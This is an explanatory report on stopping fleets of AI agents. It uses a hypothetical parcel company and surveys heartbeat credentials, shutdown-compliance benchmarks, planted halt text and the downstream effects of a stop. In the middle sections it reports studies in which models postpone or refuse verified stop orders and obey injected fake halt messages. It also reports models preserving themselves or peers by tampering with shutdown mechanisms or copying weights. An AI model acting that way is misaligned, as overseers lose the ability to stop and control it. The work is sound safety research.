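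The FBI could reach a computer only when that computer contacted the server, so the bureau kept renewing its legal permission. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* lists nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and reports that the operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. In the affidavit, the FBI counted devices that had contacted the server and "were sent" the command, and it gave the running total in unique internet addresses, each of which may belong to one computer or a whole office. The FBI had tested the command beforehand and reported a "consistent rate of disinfection", but it didn't explain how it measured that rate. In Abak's terms, the FBI had good evidence of dispatch but weak evidence of enforcement on each computer.

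Other ways of counting give very different results. At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, more than ten times the final count. One computer can appear under many addresses over a year, so the difference doesn't show how many infected computers were missed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that authorities in the wider ten-country campaign sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses. An operator who counted commands sent would have overstated the number of addresses reached almost elevenfold.

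### Letting permission lapse

Both operations depended on the infected computers making contact. An operator can avoid that dependence by issuing permissions that expire, so an agent that never receives the stop command still loses its access.

Access tokens usually expire, but slowly. Okta, which sells identity-management software, offers a "kill switch" for AI agents that illustrates current practice. An administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but those it already holds remain valid until they expire or the administrator explicitly revokes them. Okta has no automatic trigger yet, and it advises customers who want a near-immediate response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for staff.

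Suppose the parcel company stops its coordinator at 14:00 and does nothing else. A worker with a one-hour token issued at 13:59 is now a zombie agent and can keep using that token until 14:59.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes to shorten this period to seconds. Deochake works for SentinelOne, a security vendor. In the scheme, each parent agent regularly signs a heartbeat, and its sub-agents must show a recent one whenever they authenticate to a service. Before any of this starts, the parent gives each sub-agent a credential that ties it to the parent's heartbeat key, and every service stores the public half of that key. The scheme then works as follows:

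1. The parent divides time into numbered intervals of length Δ_h. In each interval it signs a message derived from its public key and the interval's number, and sends the result to its sub-agents.
2. When a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with the latest heartbeat.
3. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent enough, that the parent signed it, that the credential ties this sub-agent to this parent, and that the sub-agent signed the reply.

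These checks require only the stored key and the service's own clock, so they work even when the service can't reach a central authority. The operator stops the sub-agents by stopping the parent. No new heartbeats appear after that, and the last one soon becomes too old to pass.

Deochake calls the longest time for which a sub-agent can still authenticate after its parent's shutdown the zombie window, W_z, and proves an upper limit for it:

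W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε

W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. Deochake suggests a heartbeat interval Δ_h of 10 seconds and a W_max of 30 seconds, so a service accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old. If the parent signs a heartbeat at 14:00:00 and stops immediately, the service accepts that heartbeat until 14:00:40, which covers the interval in which it was signed and the next three. If the service's clock is five seconds slow, it accepts the heartbeat until 14:00:45.

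Forty seconds is a 90-fold improvement on a typical token, which lasts an hour, but only a 7.5-fold improvement on a certificate that lasts five minutes.

Deochake also tested the scheme with agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model. In one test, the orchestrator (the coordinator) of five workers shut down. Workers with ordinary tokens went on to make 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds the test lasted. Workers that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, a worker had instructions to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It tried, but all ten attempts failed. Deochake's chart compares the 175 calls with zero for the heartbeat scheme, but the zero leaves out calls made before the window closed, so it is fairer to compare 175 with 48.

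The largest of these tests had 49 agents on four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the root stopped, the other 48 all lost access within 16.0 seconds, under the 20-second limit for the settings used. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over its 8-second limit, although Deochake counts this as a pass.

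The published procedure checks only the heartbeat of an agent's immediate parent, which would leave a gap for the parcel company. A worker's parent is its regional agent, so if the company stopped only the coordinator, the regional agents could keep signing heartbeats and the workers could keep working. The services would have to check the coordinator's heartbeat as well. Deochake probably intends this, since he notes elsewhere that the number of signatures to check grows with the number of levels. The test results are also consistent with this, because all the levels lost access at about the same time.

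### What heartbeats can't stop

Like revocation, a missing heartbeat prevents an agent from authenticating only at services that check, and it doesn't stop the agent from running. The 40-second limit also excludes the time it takes someone to notice the problem and stop the parent.

Still, heartbeats would help with the eight unanswered commands. The company wouldn't know whether those agents were running, but after about 40 seconds it would know that they could no longer use its payment gateway. The same would be true of the forgotten worker on the depot's laptop. The company would need a complete list of the services its agents can use, which is probably much shorter and more stable than a list of agents.

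The scheme fails if an intruder steals the parent's heartbeat key, because the intruder can then sign heartbeats indefinitely. The company then has to tell every service to stop trusting the key, which requires the network connection the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware from which nobody can copy it, but a hijacked coordinator could presumably still use the hardware to sign new heartbeats for as long as the coordinator was running.

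A network partition can cause a similar problem. Permission still expires on time if the partition separates a service from the central authority, or a parent from its sub-agents. But if it separates the operator from the coordinator, the coordinator can keep the whole fleet running while the operator has no way to stop it. The parcel company would do better to have a small program under the operator's direct control sign the heartbeats, so that agents also lose permission when contact with the operator is lost.

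The drawback is that services can't distinguish lost heartbeats from a shutdown. With the suggested settings, a healthy fleet loses its access after 40 seconds without heartbeats, even if that causes harm elsewhere. Scattered losses matter less. When Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents with 10 per cent of heartbeats lost at random, services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of the sub-agents' attempts. Even that figure may overstate the problem, because a sub-agent has to miss four heartbeats in a row before it loses access, which should happen about 0.01 per cent of the time at this loss rate. Most of the refusals must have had another cause, perhaps that some sub-agents missed their first heartbeat and had none to show.

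One remedy is for the parent to sign and hand out some heartbeats in advance. With three issued early, the rate of wrongful refusals in the simulation fell to 0.01 per cent. Deochake says this improves reliability without reducing safety, but the sub-agents keep those heartbeats when the parent stops. Three extra intervals would stretch the worst case from 40 seconds to about 70, unless the company could also tell every service to reject the old key.

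## Do AI agents obey a stop request once they have verified it?

Most of the methods so far work without the agents' cooperation. A supervisor closes a worker regardless of what the model inside it would have done next, and a service refuses a worker's requests if it has received no recent heartbeat. The alternative is to show the order to the model as text, which works only if the model complies. One advantage is that the model has a record of its recent actions, such as the van it has just cancelled. A request may also be all that an outsider can send to an agent on another firm's machines.

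*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compares two ways of stopping an agent, using the same task and six models. In 120 runs, a program outside the model scanned everything the agent's tools returned and ended the agent's loop when it found a halt marker. All 120 runs stopped. In another 120 runs, the marker reached the model, which was left to decide whether to stop. Only 28 of those runs stopped, 20 of them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first result doesn't measure AI behaviour, since the program ends the loop automatically, but it shows how much stopping depends on whether the decision is left to the model.

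Some of the models noticed the request and carried on anyway. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the agents never mentioned a halt request when it appeared in a command's output, but always did when it appeared in the conversation. None of the 40 agents stopped in either case. Those that noticed the request tended to finish checking their current server and then report that someone had asked them to halt.

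Those two models are old, but newer models wouldn't fix one weakness in the outside program. It reacts to the marker without checking who wrote it, so anyone who could get the marker into an email that the agent reads could stop that agent every time.

### Testing models with signed requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models and gave them a way to check who had sent the request. Their method turns any record of an agent at work into a shutdown test:

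1. Take the record of an agent working on a task.
2. Cut it off at some point.
3. Insert a stop request and ask the model for its next reply.

The model can stop, postpone the stop, refuse it, or request a signature check. If it requests a check, an ordinary program checks the signature and returns "VERIFIED" with a short code that identifies the operator's public key. The model's instructions contained that code from the start. The model then has to choose again, because the check doesn't stop anything by itself.

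The seven models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the comparatively small Qwen 3.8 27B. The records came from three sets of programming work: SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs on a command line) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each set, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points, for a total of 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 trials.

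On average, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, but rates varied widely between models. Qwen's rate was 0.9 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

These figures count only replies in which the agent postponed stopping, refused to stop or went on with the task. They leave out empty and garbled replies, which did no work but didn't stop either. With those included, 3.2 per cent of replies on SWE-bench, 9.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 3.3 per cent on SWE-chat failed to register a stop.

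Even a low rate matters in a large fleet. If each agent independently fails to stop with probability p, the chance that all 253 of the parcel company's agents stop is:

P(all stop) = (1 − p)^253

If each worker has a 1 per cent chance of ignoring the order, the chance that all of them stop is about 8 per cent, and two or three carry on in a typical shutdown. If each has a 0.3 per cent chance, the chance that all of them stop is still only 47 per cent. These failures probably wouldn't be independent, because the workers run the same model and would receive the same words. The company might see a dozen clean shutdowns and then one in which forty workers ignore the order.

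### With and without the check

Biyani and colleagues also sent the six requests as plain text, with no signature and no way to check one. The published comparison overstates the difference between the two conditions, because it counts every reply that didn't stop as non-compliance only in the runs without the check. The table scores both conditions the same way for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Published non-compliance, with check | All replies that didn't stop, with check | All replies that didn't stop, without check |
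|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

On this reading, Qwen's failures to stop roughly halve instead of falling by three quarters, and Fable 5's failure rate falls from 23.0 to 6.1 per cent instead of to zero. Across the seven models, the average failure rate falls from 17 to 10 per cent on Terminal-Bench and from 7 to 3 per cent on SWE-bench.

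DeepSeek, by contrast, has four times as many failures to stop with the check as without it, although its published rates on Terminal-Bench look similar (8.5 per cent with the check, 6.7 without). Most of the additional failures are empty or malformed replies, so the extra protocol may simply have made it harder for the model to follow the reply format.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the check. In the runs with the check, the instructions also named a trusted operator, and the text of each request called it a signed directive. These runs used ten cut-off points per task and wording, against one in the other runs. GPT-5.6-Sol asked for a check in only about 7 per cent of its Terminal-Bench trials, yet stopped in 99.7 per cent of them. The word "signed", which anyone can type, may have been enough to make that model stop.

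### Refusing a verified order

Some models confirmed that the order was genuine and still didn't stop, but this was rare. Of the replies that followed a successful check, about 1.1 per cent were non-compliant on SWE-chat, 0.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 per cent on SWE-bench. The highest rates were Qwen's on SWE-chat, at 5.4 per cent, and DeepSeek's on Terminal-Bench, at 4.0 per cent. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of non-compliant replies came after a successful check, but most SWE-chat replies overall included one.

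On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with the stop request in 1.8 per cent of trials after a successful check and in 28.7 per cent of the others. Checking may not have caused this difference, because the models chose whether to check. A model that has already dismissed the request as fake has little reason to verify it, so the low figure may reflect which requests Qwen took seriously.

In one of the more clearly explained refusals, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Other refusals look more like mistakes. In about 18 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies whose reasons the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop and asked for no extra time, but then chose the command for postponing.

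The wording of the stop request also affected compliance. A warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget (its allowance of text to process) produced the most non-compliance on SWE-bench. Kimi responded to one such warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", so an agent can evidently treat a stop order that cites a shortage as a deadline. Without the signature check, the same warning failed to stop 31 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 3 per cent for a message saying that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt.

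A separate AI model sorted the stated reasons for not complying into categories. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39 per cent), followed by putting the task first (22 per cent). On SWE-bench, more than half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a stated reason may not be the real one. There was no category for self-preservation, so the results can't show whether any model was avoiding shutdown for its own sake.

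A more mundane explanation for some of the refusals is that the instructions listed postponing and refusing among the actions a model "may use" and never said that a verified stop outranks the task. A model that postponed was therefore choosing an option its operator had given it. Clearer instructions might well remove many of these cases, though the experiment didn't include any.

Several other features of the test limit what it can predict about a live service. The models were reading replayed histories, and the test blocked any task command they issued. Replying "terminate" did not stop a running process. The test also can't detect an agent that prevents the request from being sent, for example by persuading its operator that all is well. All the tasks involved programming, so the rates may not carry over to booking vans.

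Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models rated each transcript from 0 to 1 on how much it looked like an evaluation. The two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98, and SWE-chat scored 0.79. Real deployment transcripts from a separate collection scored 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests seem about as realistic as actual use. However, the models under test may not have seen the tests the same way as the models that rated them.

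### Obeying a fake one

A model that always stops when asked will also stop for a fake request. Biyani and colleagues planted the "human overseer" message inside files and database results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, 32 times for each model. The right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times, Grok 4.6 15 times and GPT-5.6-Sol 12 times. Kimi and DeepSeek each stopped five times, Fable 5 once and Qwen never.

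The researchers conclude that without a way to check the source of a stop request, agents trade disobeying genuine requests for obeying planted ones, or the reverse. Gemini rarely disobeyed genuine requests but usually obeyed planted ones, while Qwen obeyed no planted requests but disobeyed nearly half of the genuine ones.

That comparison sets one wording of the planted request against six wordings of the genuine one. With the overseer wording alone, and still no signature check, Fable 5 stopped for 96 per cent of genuine requests and Qwen for 82 per cent. Kimi and DeepSeek stopped for all of them. So four of the seven models could usually tell a request that arrived at the end of the terminal's output from the same words inside a file. The trade-off is real for Gemini, but it isn't a law. (The samples are small, with about 50 genuine and 32 planted requests per model.)

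Nobody has shown that a signature check most helps the models that most often obey planted stop requests, although one would expect it to. The planted requests all came from runs without the check. In the benchmark runs that had one, every accepted check returned "VERIFIED", so no model had to decide what to do after asking for a check and learning that the signature was bad. The experiment also had no planted request that falsely claimed to carry a signature. Such a request would be an important test for GPT-5.6-Sol, which seldom checks and which stopped for more than a third of the planted requests.

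The parcel company can avoid relying on the model's judgement by checking signatures before the text reaches the model. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, built such a filter for an agent that deletes files. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before any model saw them. Leong describes this as a test that the code works, not as evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. The filter did not protect against an insider. An intermediary with valid permission obtained deletions covered by that permission in 31 of 42 trials. Such a filter would also let through a stop order signed with a stolen or misused key.

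### Stopping an agent without a key

If models sometimes obey text from strangers, a website owner might use such text to halt a harmful agent run by someone else. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) presents KillBench, which measures how well this works. The researchers gave web agents harmful tasks, put text meant to halt them on a page they would visit, and recorded whether the agents stopped at once, later or never.

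The best combination of text, model and set-up halted 98 per cent of the agents that reached the page, but the most effective text averaged only 47 per cent across all models and set-ups. Averaged over the texts, GPT-5.2 stopped about five times as often as Gemma 4. Every kind of text was less effective when the agent's operator had told it to ignore such messages, as a malicious operator presumably would.

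The halting texts stopped harmless agents too. Agents on GPT-5.2 completed 79 per cent of ordinary tasks when the pages contained no halting text, but at most 22 per cent with the most effective texts in place. The tests guaranteed that the agent would see the text. In real use some agents would never open the page, so Lee and colleagues treat their halt rates as upper limits.

This is a poor way for the parcel company to stop the broker's agent. It also gives the company good reason to worry about its own workers, because they read email from anyone. The company can still refuse to serve the broker's agent, which doesn't depend on that agent obeying.

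### When other agents are involved

The experiments so far have given a stop request to one agent at a time, whereas a worker at the parcel company works alongside 252 others. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models shutdown decisions under three conditions: about themselves alone, about themselves with another agent involved, and about another agent.

With a peer present, GPT-4o's rate of preserving itself rose from 1 to 43 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2 to 83 per cent. Yang also found that models protected the other agent, and describes earlier reports of models that inflated another model's performance scores, tampered with its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) to keep it from being shut down. Some models, however, complied fully.

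The decisions were constructed, and a change in the scenario can alter a model's answer without revealing a lasting preference for protecting anyone. GPT-4o is also long out of date. Still, the finding is another reason for the company not to pass a stop order down through its regional agents. A regional agent that had to shut down its own 20 workers would face this kind of decision, as would an AI monitor that had to report a misbehaving agent of the same make.

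### Dividing the work between supervisor and model

A valid signature gives a model better grounds for believing that a stop order is genuine, but the model can still keep working. The supervisor should therefore carry out the stop. It can use the 30 seconds of clean-up time to tell the model that the service is ending, which leaves less to clean up if the model cooperates. The supervisor closes the model even if it objects, misreads the notice or replies with nonsense.

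A supervisor can reliably stop the agents only if they can't interfere with it. Biyani and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. The agents' accounts should not have permission to change the supervisor's files or settings, or to shut it down.

The supervisor can also limit false stops. If a worker quits because of something it read in a customer's email, the supervisor will find no signed stop on disk and can restart the worker. Someone has to set the email aside first, or the restarted worker may read it and quit too.

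The notice to the model should say plainly that the order outranks the task. It shouldn't mention a shortage of time or money, and it shouldn't offer postponement, which would amount to giving the model a brief veto. The company also has to repeat its tests whenever it changes models. In a smaller trial by Biyani and colleagues, a plain, unsigned "stop now" failed in 44 per cent of 50 SWE-bench tasks with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 but never failed with Opus 5, also from Anthropic.

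## What can go wrong elsewhere when every agent stops at once?

Suppose the supervisors work perfectly and close all 253 of the parcel company's agents at 14:00. The bank, the depots, the customs broker and the customers carry on, but some of them were waiting for an agent to act. The consequences for them are the stop's downstream effects, which occur even when the stop is justified and flawlessly executed.

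### What the agents leave behind

Requests that have already left an agent usually complete, as with the payment instruction discussed earlier. Cancelling an agent may not even cancel the tool it is using on the same machine. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six software packages for building agents, using small programs with no AI model in them. With each package, Khan produced a case in which the tool acted after the caller had been told that the run was cancelled. In the five Python packages, this happened when the tool ran on its own thread, a separate strand of work that the cancellation didn't reach. Three of the five cancelled cleanly when Khan wrote the tool so that it could be interrupted. The tests show that late actions can happen, but they don't measure how often.

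A supervisor that forces the whole program to close avoids this problem, because the thread ends too. But it can't stop work that the agent has handed to another machine. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared the stop controls of seven agent frameworks and protocols. Under MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to each other, guarantees only an attempt to stop the work.

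A stop can also leave records half written. If a supervisor closes a worker that has cancelled one van but not yet booked another, the parcel has no van, even though its record still shows one.

Repairing such a record is risky. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) replayed recorded episodes from a simulated set of apps, in which an agent's code had failed after making some of its changes. The agents then rewrote the code and continued, causing lasting harm in an estimated 25 per cent of cases (uncertainty range 16 to 34). In two thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated an action it had already taken. In the others, it deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. These agents had hit errors in their own code rather than a shutdown, and most of the episodes came from older models. But a new agent or employee who takes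 over a terminated worker's task has the same problem, with less information about what the worker had already tried.

Scheduled and delegated work can continue even after an operator's checks show that the agent has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has queued a message and reserved something with an outside provider. The operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. In the paper's tests, which involved no real providers, a late scheduled action went through when the operator relied on cancellation alone or only withdrew authority at its source. It failed when the service that would carry out the action had instructions to refuse anything under the old authority.

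Other services may wait for a reply or keep resending their requests. If the broker's agent has requested the value of a shipment from a worker, it may hold the customs filing until it gets a reply, or it may repeat the request every minute. Thousands of repeated messages could then be waiting when the company's agents restart.

Restarting agents can repeat actions they had already taken. When Khan paused a LangGraph program and resumed it, the framework reran the interrupted step from its beginning, so an action taken before the pause happened twice. Three other packages kept a record of completed work and didn't repeat it. Restarted agents can also recreate the original problem. Zhan and colleagues recount that during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the software repository that its agents had turned into a message board. Within two days, newly started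 agents had built another board.

An immediate halt can also destroy evidence. An agent's context, including the instructions it received and the results of its last few actions, may exist only in memory. When the supervisor closes the program, investigators lose information that might have explained the double payments, and staff lose their best guide to what needs repair. Suspending the agents and copying their memory to disk before closing them would preserve this information.

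When an agent stops, the equipment it controls stays in whatever state the last command left it. Zhan and colleagues tested agents that controlled real lamps in three meeting rooms and a lobby. When their system blocked a faulty agent, its room received 1.8 lamp commands per run on average instead of 10, so some lamps presumably stayed on or off when they shouldn't have. The same problem would be much more serious if a regional agent at the parcel company controlled the heating in a depot or a cold store full of medicines.

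### The library that 587 wallets needed

Ethereum is a public blockchain that stores programs (smart contracts) as well as money. In 2017 the software company Parity offered wallets that released funds only when several owners had signed. To avoid storing the same code many times, the wallets relied on one shared contract, called the library.

Parity had never run the library's set-up function, so the library had no owner. On 6 November 2017 a user called devops199 ran that function, became the owner and then triggered the library's self-destruct function. According to Parity's post-mortem, as quoted by the security company Sophos, this blocked 513,774.16 ether in 587 wallets. The ether was worth roughly $150 million at the time. Its owners no longer had a working program to move it, though nobody had stolen it.

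Coin Bureau, a cryptocurrency site, reports that the self-destruct function was originally meant to retire a single wallet, and that Parity carried it over when it copied and modified the wallet's code to make the library. The command was safe for one wallet but became dangerous once hundreds of others depended on the code it destroyed. This was unclear at first, and one participant in the GitHub discussion *anyone can kill your contract* asked whether the dependent wallets would be affected at all.

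According to the law firm Proskauer, a GitHub user had recommended in August that Parity run the set-up function itself. Parity treated this as a suggested improvement and left it for a later update.

Ethereum accepted the command because it came from the library's registered owner. The signature checks in the parcel company's supervisors likewise establish that the issuer governs the agents in the scope, but they don't show whether anyone else relies on those agents.

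Stopped AI agents are usually easier to recover than the library was. Reviving the library would have required a change to Ethereum itself, and the blog Hacking Distributed (2017) warned that some of the proposals it examined would make it even harder to reason about how contracts interact. An AI company can normally restart its agents from copies of the model and the harness. Losing something that has no copy, such as an encryption key, is closer to what happened to the library. If the parcel company's shutdown procedure deleted the vault that holds its agents' credentials, and the accounts department kept its passwords there too, restarting the agents wouldn't bring those passwords back.

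### The command that removed too many servers

S3 is Amazon's file-storage service, on which many websites and other Amazon services rely. At 9:37 a.m. on 28 February 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing system meant to remove a few servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that the engineer was authorized to run the command and followed an established procedure, but entered one input incorrectly. The command removed more servers than intended, including many that supported two other parts of S3. One part tracked where every file in the region was, and the other allocated space for new files.

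Both parts needed a full restart. AWS routinely removed servers and had designed S3 to survive the loss of many of them, but it hadn't completely restarted either part in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in the meantime, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. S3 was back to normal at 13:54, more than four hours after the command. Some services that depended on it had built up a backlog and needed longer.

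For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its public dashboard, because the software for doing so depended on S3. AWS posted on Twitter instead. The parcel company could easily make the same mistake. If the operations director's screen gets its data from the coordinator, it will go blank just when she wants to know whether the stop has worked.

AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot take any part of the system below its minimum capacity. These are sensible protections against a typing error, but they would obstruct an emergency stop, which has to take capacity to zero quickly. The company running the AI service would need a separate command for a full stop. It could still guard against a mistyped scope by showing the signer how many agents the order covers and which outside services they have used in the past hour.

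Downstream effects may also arrive late. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage that began in a database service. The database's errors ended at 2:40 a.m., but connection errors in the service that spreads traffic across servers began at 5:30 a.m. and lasted until the afternoon. A company that checked on its partners only in the first hour after a stop could miss problems like these.

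S3's servers did predictable work, and AWS still didn't foresee how the restart would go. Agents are harder to predict, but restarting 253 of them is a much smaller job than restarting S3, so the parcel company's outage might well be shorter if its records were in order.

### Why nobody has a complete map

A program's code shows which other programs it calls, but not which ones call it. The Parity library, for example, contained no list of the wallets that used it. For ordinary software, engineers can often compile such a list by searching the code of all the other programs.

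That doesn't work well for agents, because they choose their tools and partners as they go. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that even the order of an agent's steps is often fixed only at run time. If its usual van-hire firm is full, a worker might reserve ten vans from a firm it has never used. Agents also affect each other without exchanging messages. If one worker writes a wrong depot address into a shared file, any worker that reads the file may act on it.

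The company could build a dependency map from its gateway's logs, which show who contacted whom. The map would miss anything that bypasses the gateway and anything rare, such as a tax report that an outside accountant collects once a year. It could also include contacts that don't reflect real dependencies. Zhan and colleagues watched three coding agents work on a document and marked everything that might derive from an out-of-date version. Three outdated passages caused 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board to be marked, because the system records what an agent has read but not whether it made any difference.

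The remaining effects are hidden inside other companies. The parcel company can see that the broker's agent received a form, but not that the broker has promised a warehouse an answer by 16:00. Zhu and Wang conclude that an outside service can't help prove that everything has stopped if it offers no reliable way to query its pending work, block it, let it expire or confirm that it has ended.

Incomplete records make stops broader as well as riskier. Lu points out that an operator who can't tell which tasks belong to a faulty agent may have to interrupt unrelated ones too.

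### Stopping fewer agents

Stopping fewer agents is the most obvious way to reduce downstream effects. If only region 7's workers are paying fees twice, the company could stop the 21 agents there and leave the other 232 running. But this works only if the fault has stayed in region 7, and other regions may already have read region 7's bad data.

Zhan and colleagues measured this problem in teams of seven simple software agents. They gave each team a task, planted an error in one agent's output, and raised an alert that correctly named the source. They then compared the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph with their own system, Airlock, which records what each agent has read and follows the bad data forward from its source. The table shows how often each control prevented all harmful actions after the alert, and how much of the unaffected work at risk survived without being redone.

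| Control | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint and run again | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: pause every agent the bad data reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: block only selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

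Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already used its output. Cancelling everything was safe but lost all the work in progress. Returning to a checkpoint also prevented the harmful actions, but the second run repeated 25 actions in the outside world.

The approach in the last row can still have a drawback. In a smart-home test with a late alert, Airlock kept an assistant running but blocked its lamp commands. The assistant then gave about 33 answers based on the bad schedule and no correct ones. In another test, with language models in charge of meeting rooms, the assistant that stayed on answered five of six questions correctly. A partly blocked agent is worth keeping if its remaining work is still sound.

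Airlock's own designers also ran its tests, and they assumed the agents wouldn't try to evade it. It didn't scale to anywhere near the parcel company's size. With 63 agents, the central program fell up to 90 seconds behind in reading their records, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harmful actions. For now, a company with 253 agents that doesn't know how far a fault has spread may have to choose the wide stop and accept the damage.

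### How long to leave for clean-up

Giving agents time to finish reduces the number of half-written records, but a faulty agent can use that time to do more harm. Zhan and colleagues express the time limit as an inequality. A stop command can be counted on to prevent an action only if

t + β + L < d

where t is the present time, β a small allowance for planning, L the time the command needs to reach and take effect at the right machine, and d the earliest moment at which the action could happen. They set β at 0.05 seconds and L at 0.4 seconds, although commands to their busiest machine sometimes took 2.3 seconds. Clean-up time adds directly to the left-hand side. In the smart-home test, the first preventable lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the late alert. A 30-second clean-up with lamp commands still allowed would have let through four or five, going by the average rate of requests.

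The parcel company can make a similar rough calculation. Suppose 20 faulty workers each pay a wrong fee of €40 once a minute. In 30 seconds they make ten payments, costing €400. Suppose also that other workers can finish ten half-done rebookings in those 30 seconds, each of which would otherwise take €8 worth of staff time. The clean-up saves €80 and costs up to €400, so an immediate halt is better.

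The answer changes if the gateway blocks new payments as soon as the order arrives, as in the compromise described earlier, because the €400 loss disappears and most of the €80 saving remains. So the company should decide action by action, immediately blocking those the fault involves and allowing time for the rest. To do this, it needs to be reasonably sure what the fault is. If an intruder has taken control of the workers, the company should halt everything, because even a cancellation could be part of the attack.

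The company could also stage the shutdown by region, stopping one every five minutes and checking for unexpected effects before the next. That would catch a problem like the missing S3 servers early, but region 12 would keep running for 55 minutes after the first stop, so this approach suits a planned retirement better than an emergency.

### Undoing what the agents did

Once the agents have stopped, the company may want to reverse some of their actions with compensating transactions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones, such as a refund for a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which the system returns to a saved checkpoint and runs the opposite of each outside action taken since then, if an opposite exists.

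An agent's action often can't be fully undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the party that acted must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the third condition as soon as it arrives. The company can send a correction, but it can't take back what the customer has already read.

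Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in the lowest class, essentially tools that only read. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the least reversible class and only 31 in the class that allows exact restoration. These labels are drafts produced with AI help. One of the two researchers later reviewed a sample of 150 tools and settled on ratings for 148, again mostly proposed by AI. About half of those ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the rest rated the tool's effects as harder to undo.

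Restoring an old copy can destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the saved version erased whatever a colleague had added after the agent's edit. A method that merged the two versions kept both when the changes were in different paragraphs, and set overlapping changes aside. If the parcel company restored its bookings database to its 13:00 state, it would lose every booking its human staff had made since.

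*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* warns that the order of the reversals matters too. If a worker opened an account with a depot and then paid money into it, the company has to recover the money before it closes the account. Since agents choose their steps at run time, nobody can write the reversal sequence in advance. The system therefore has to log each step as it happens, preferably with a link to the instruction that led to it, as *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, recommends. The survey found a way to roll back in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

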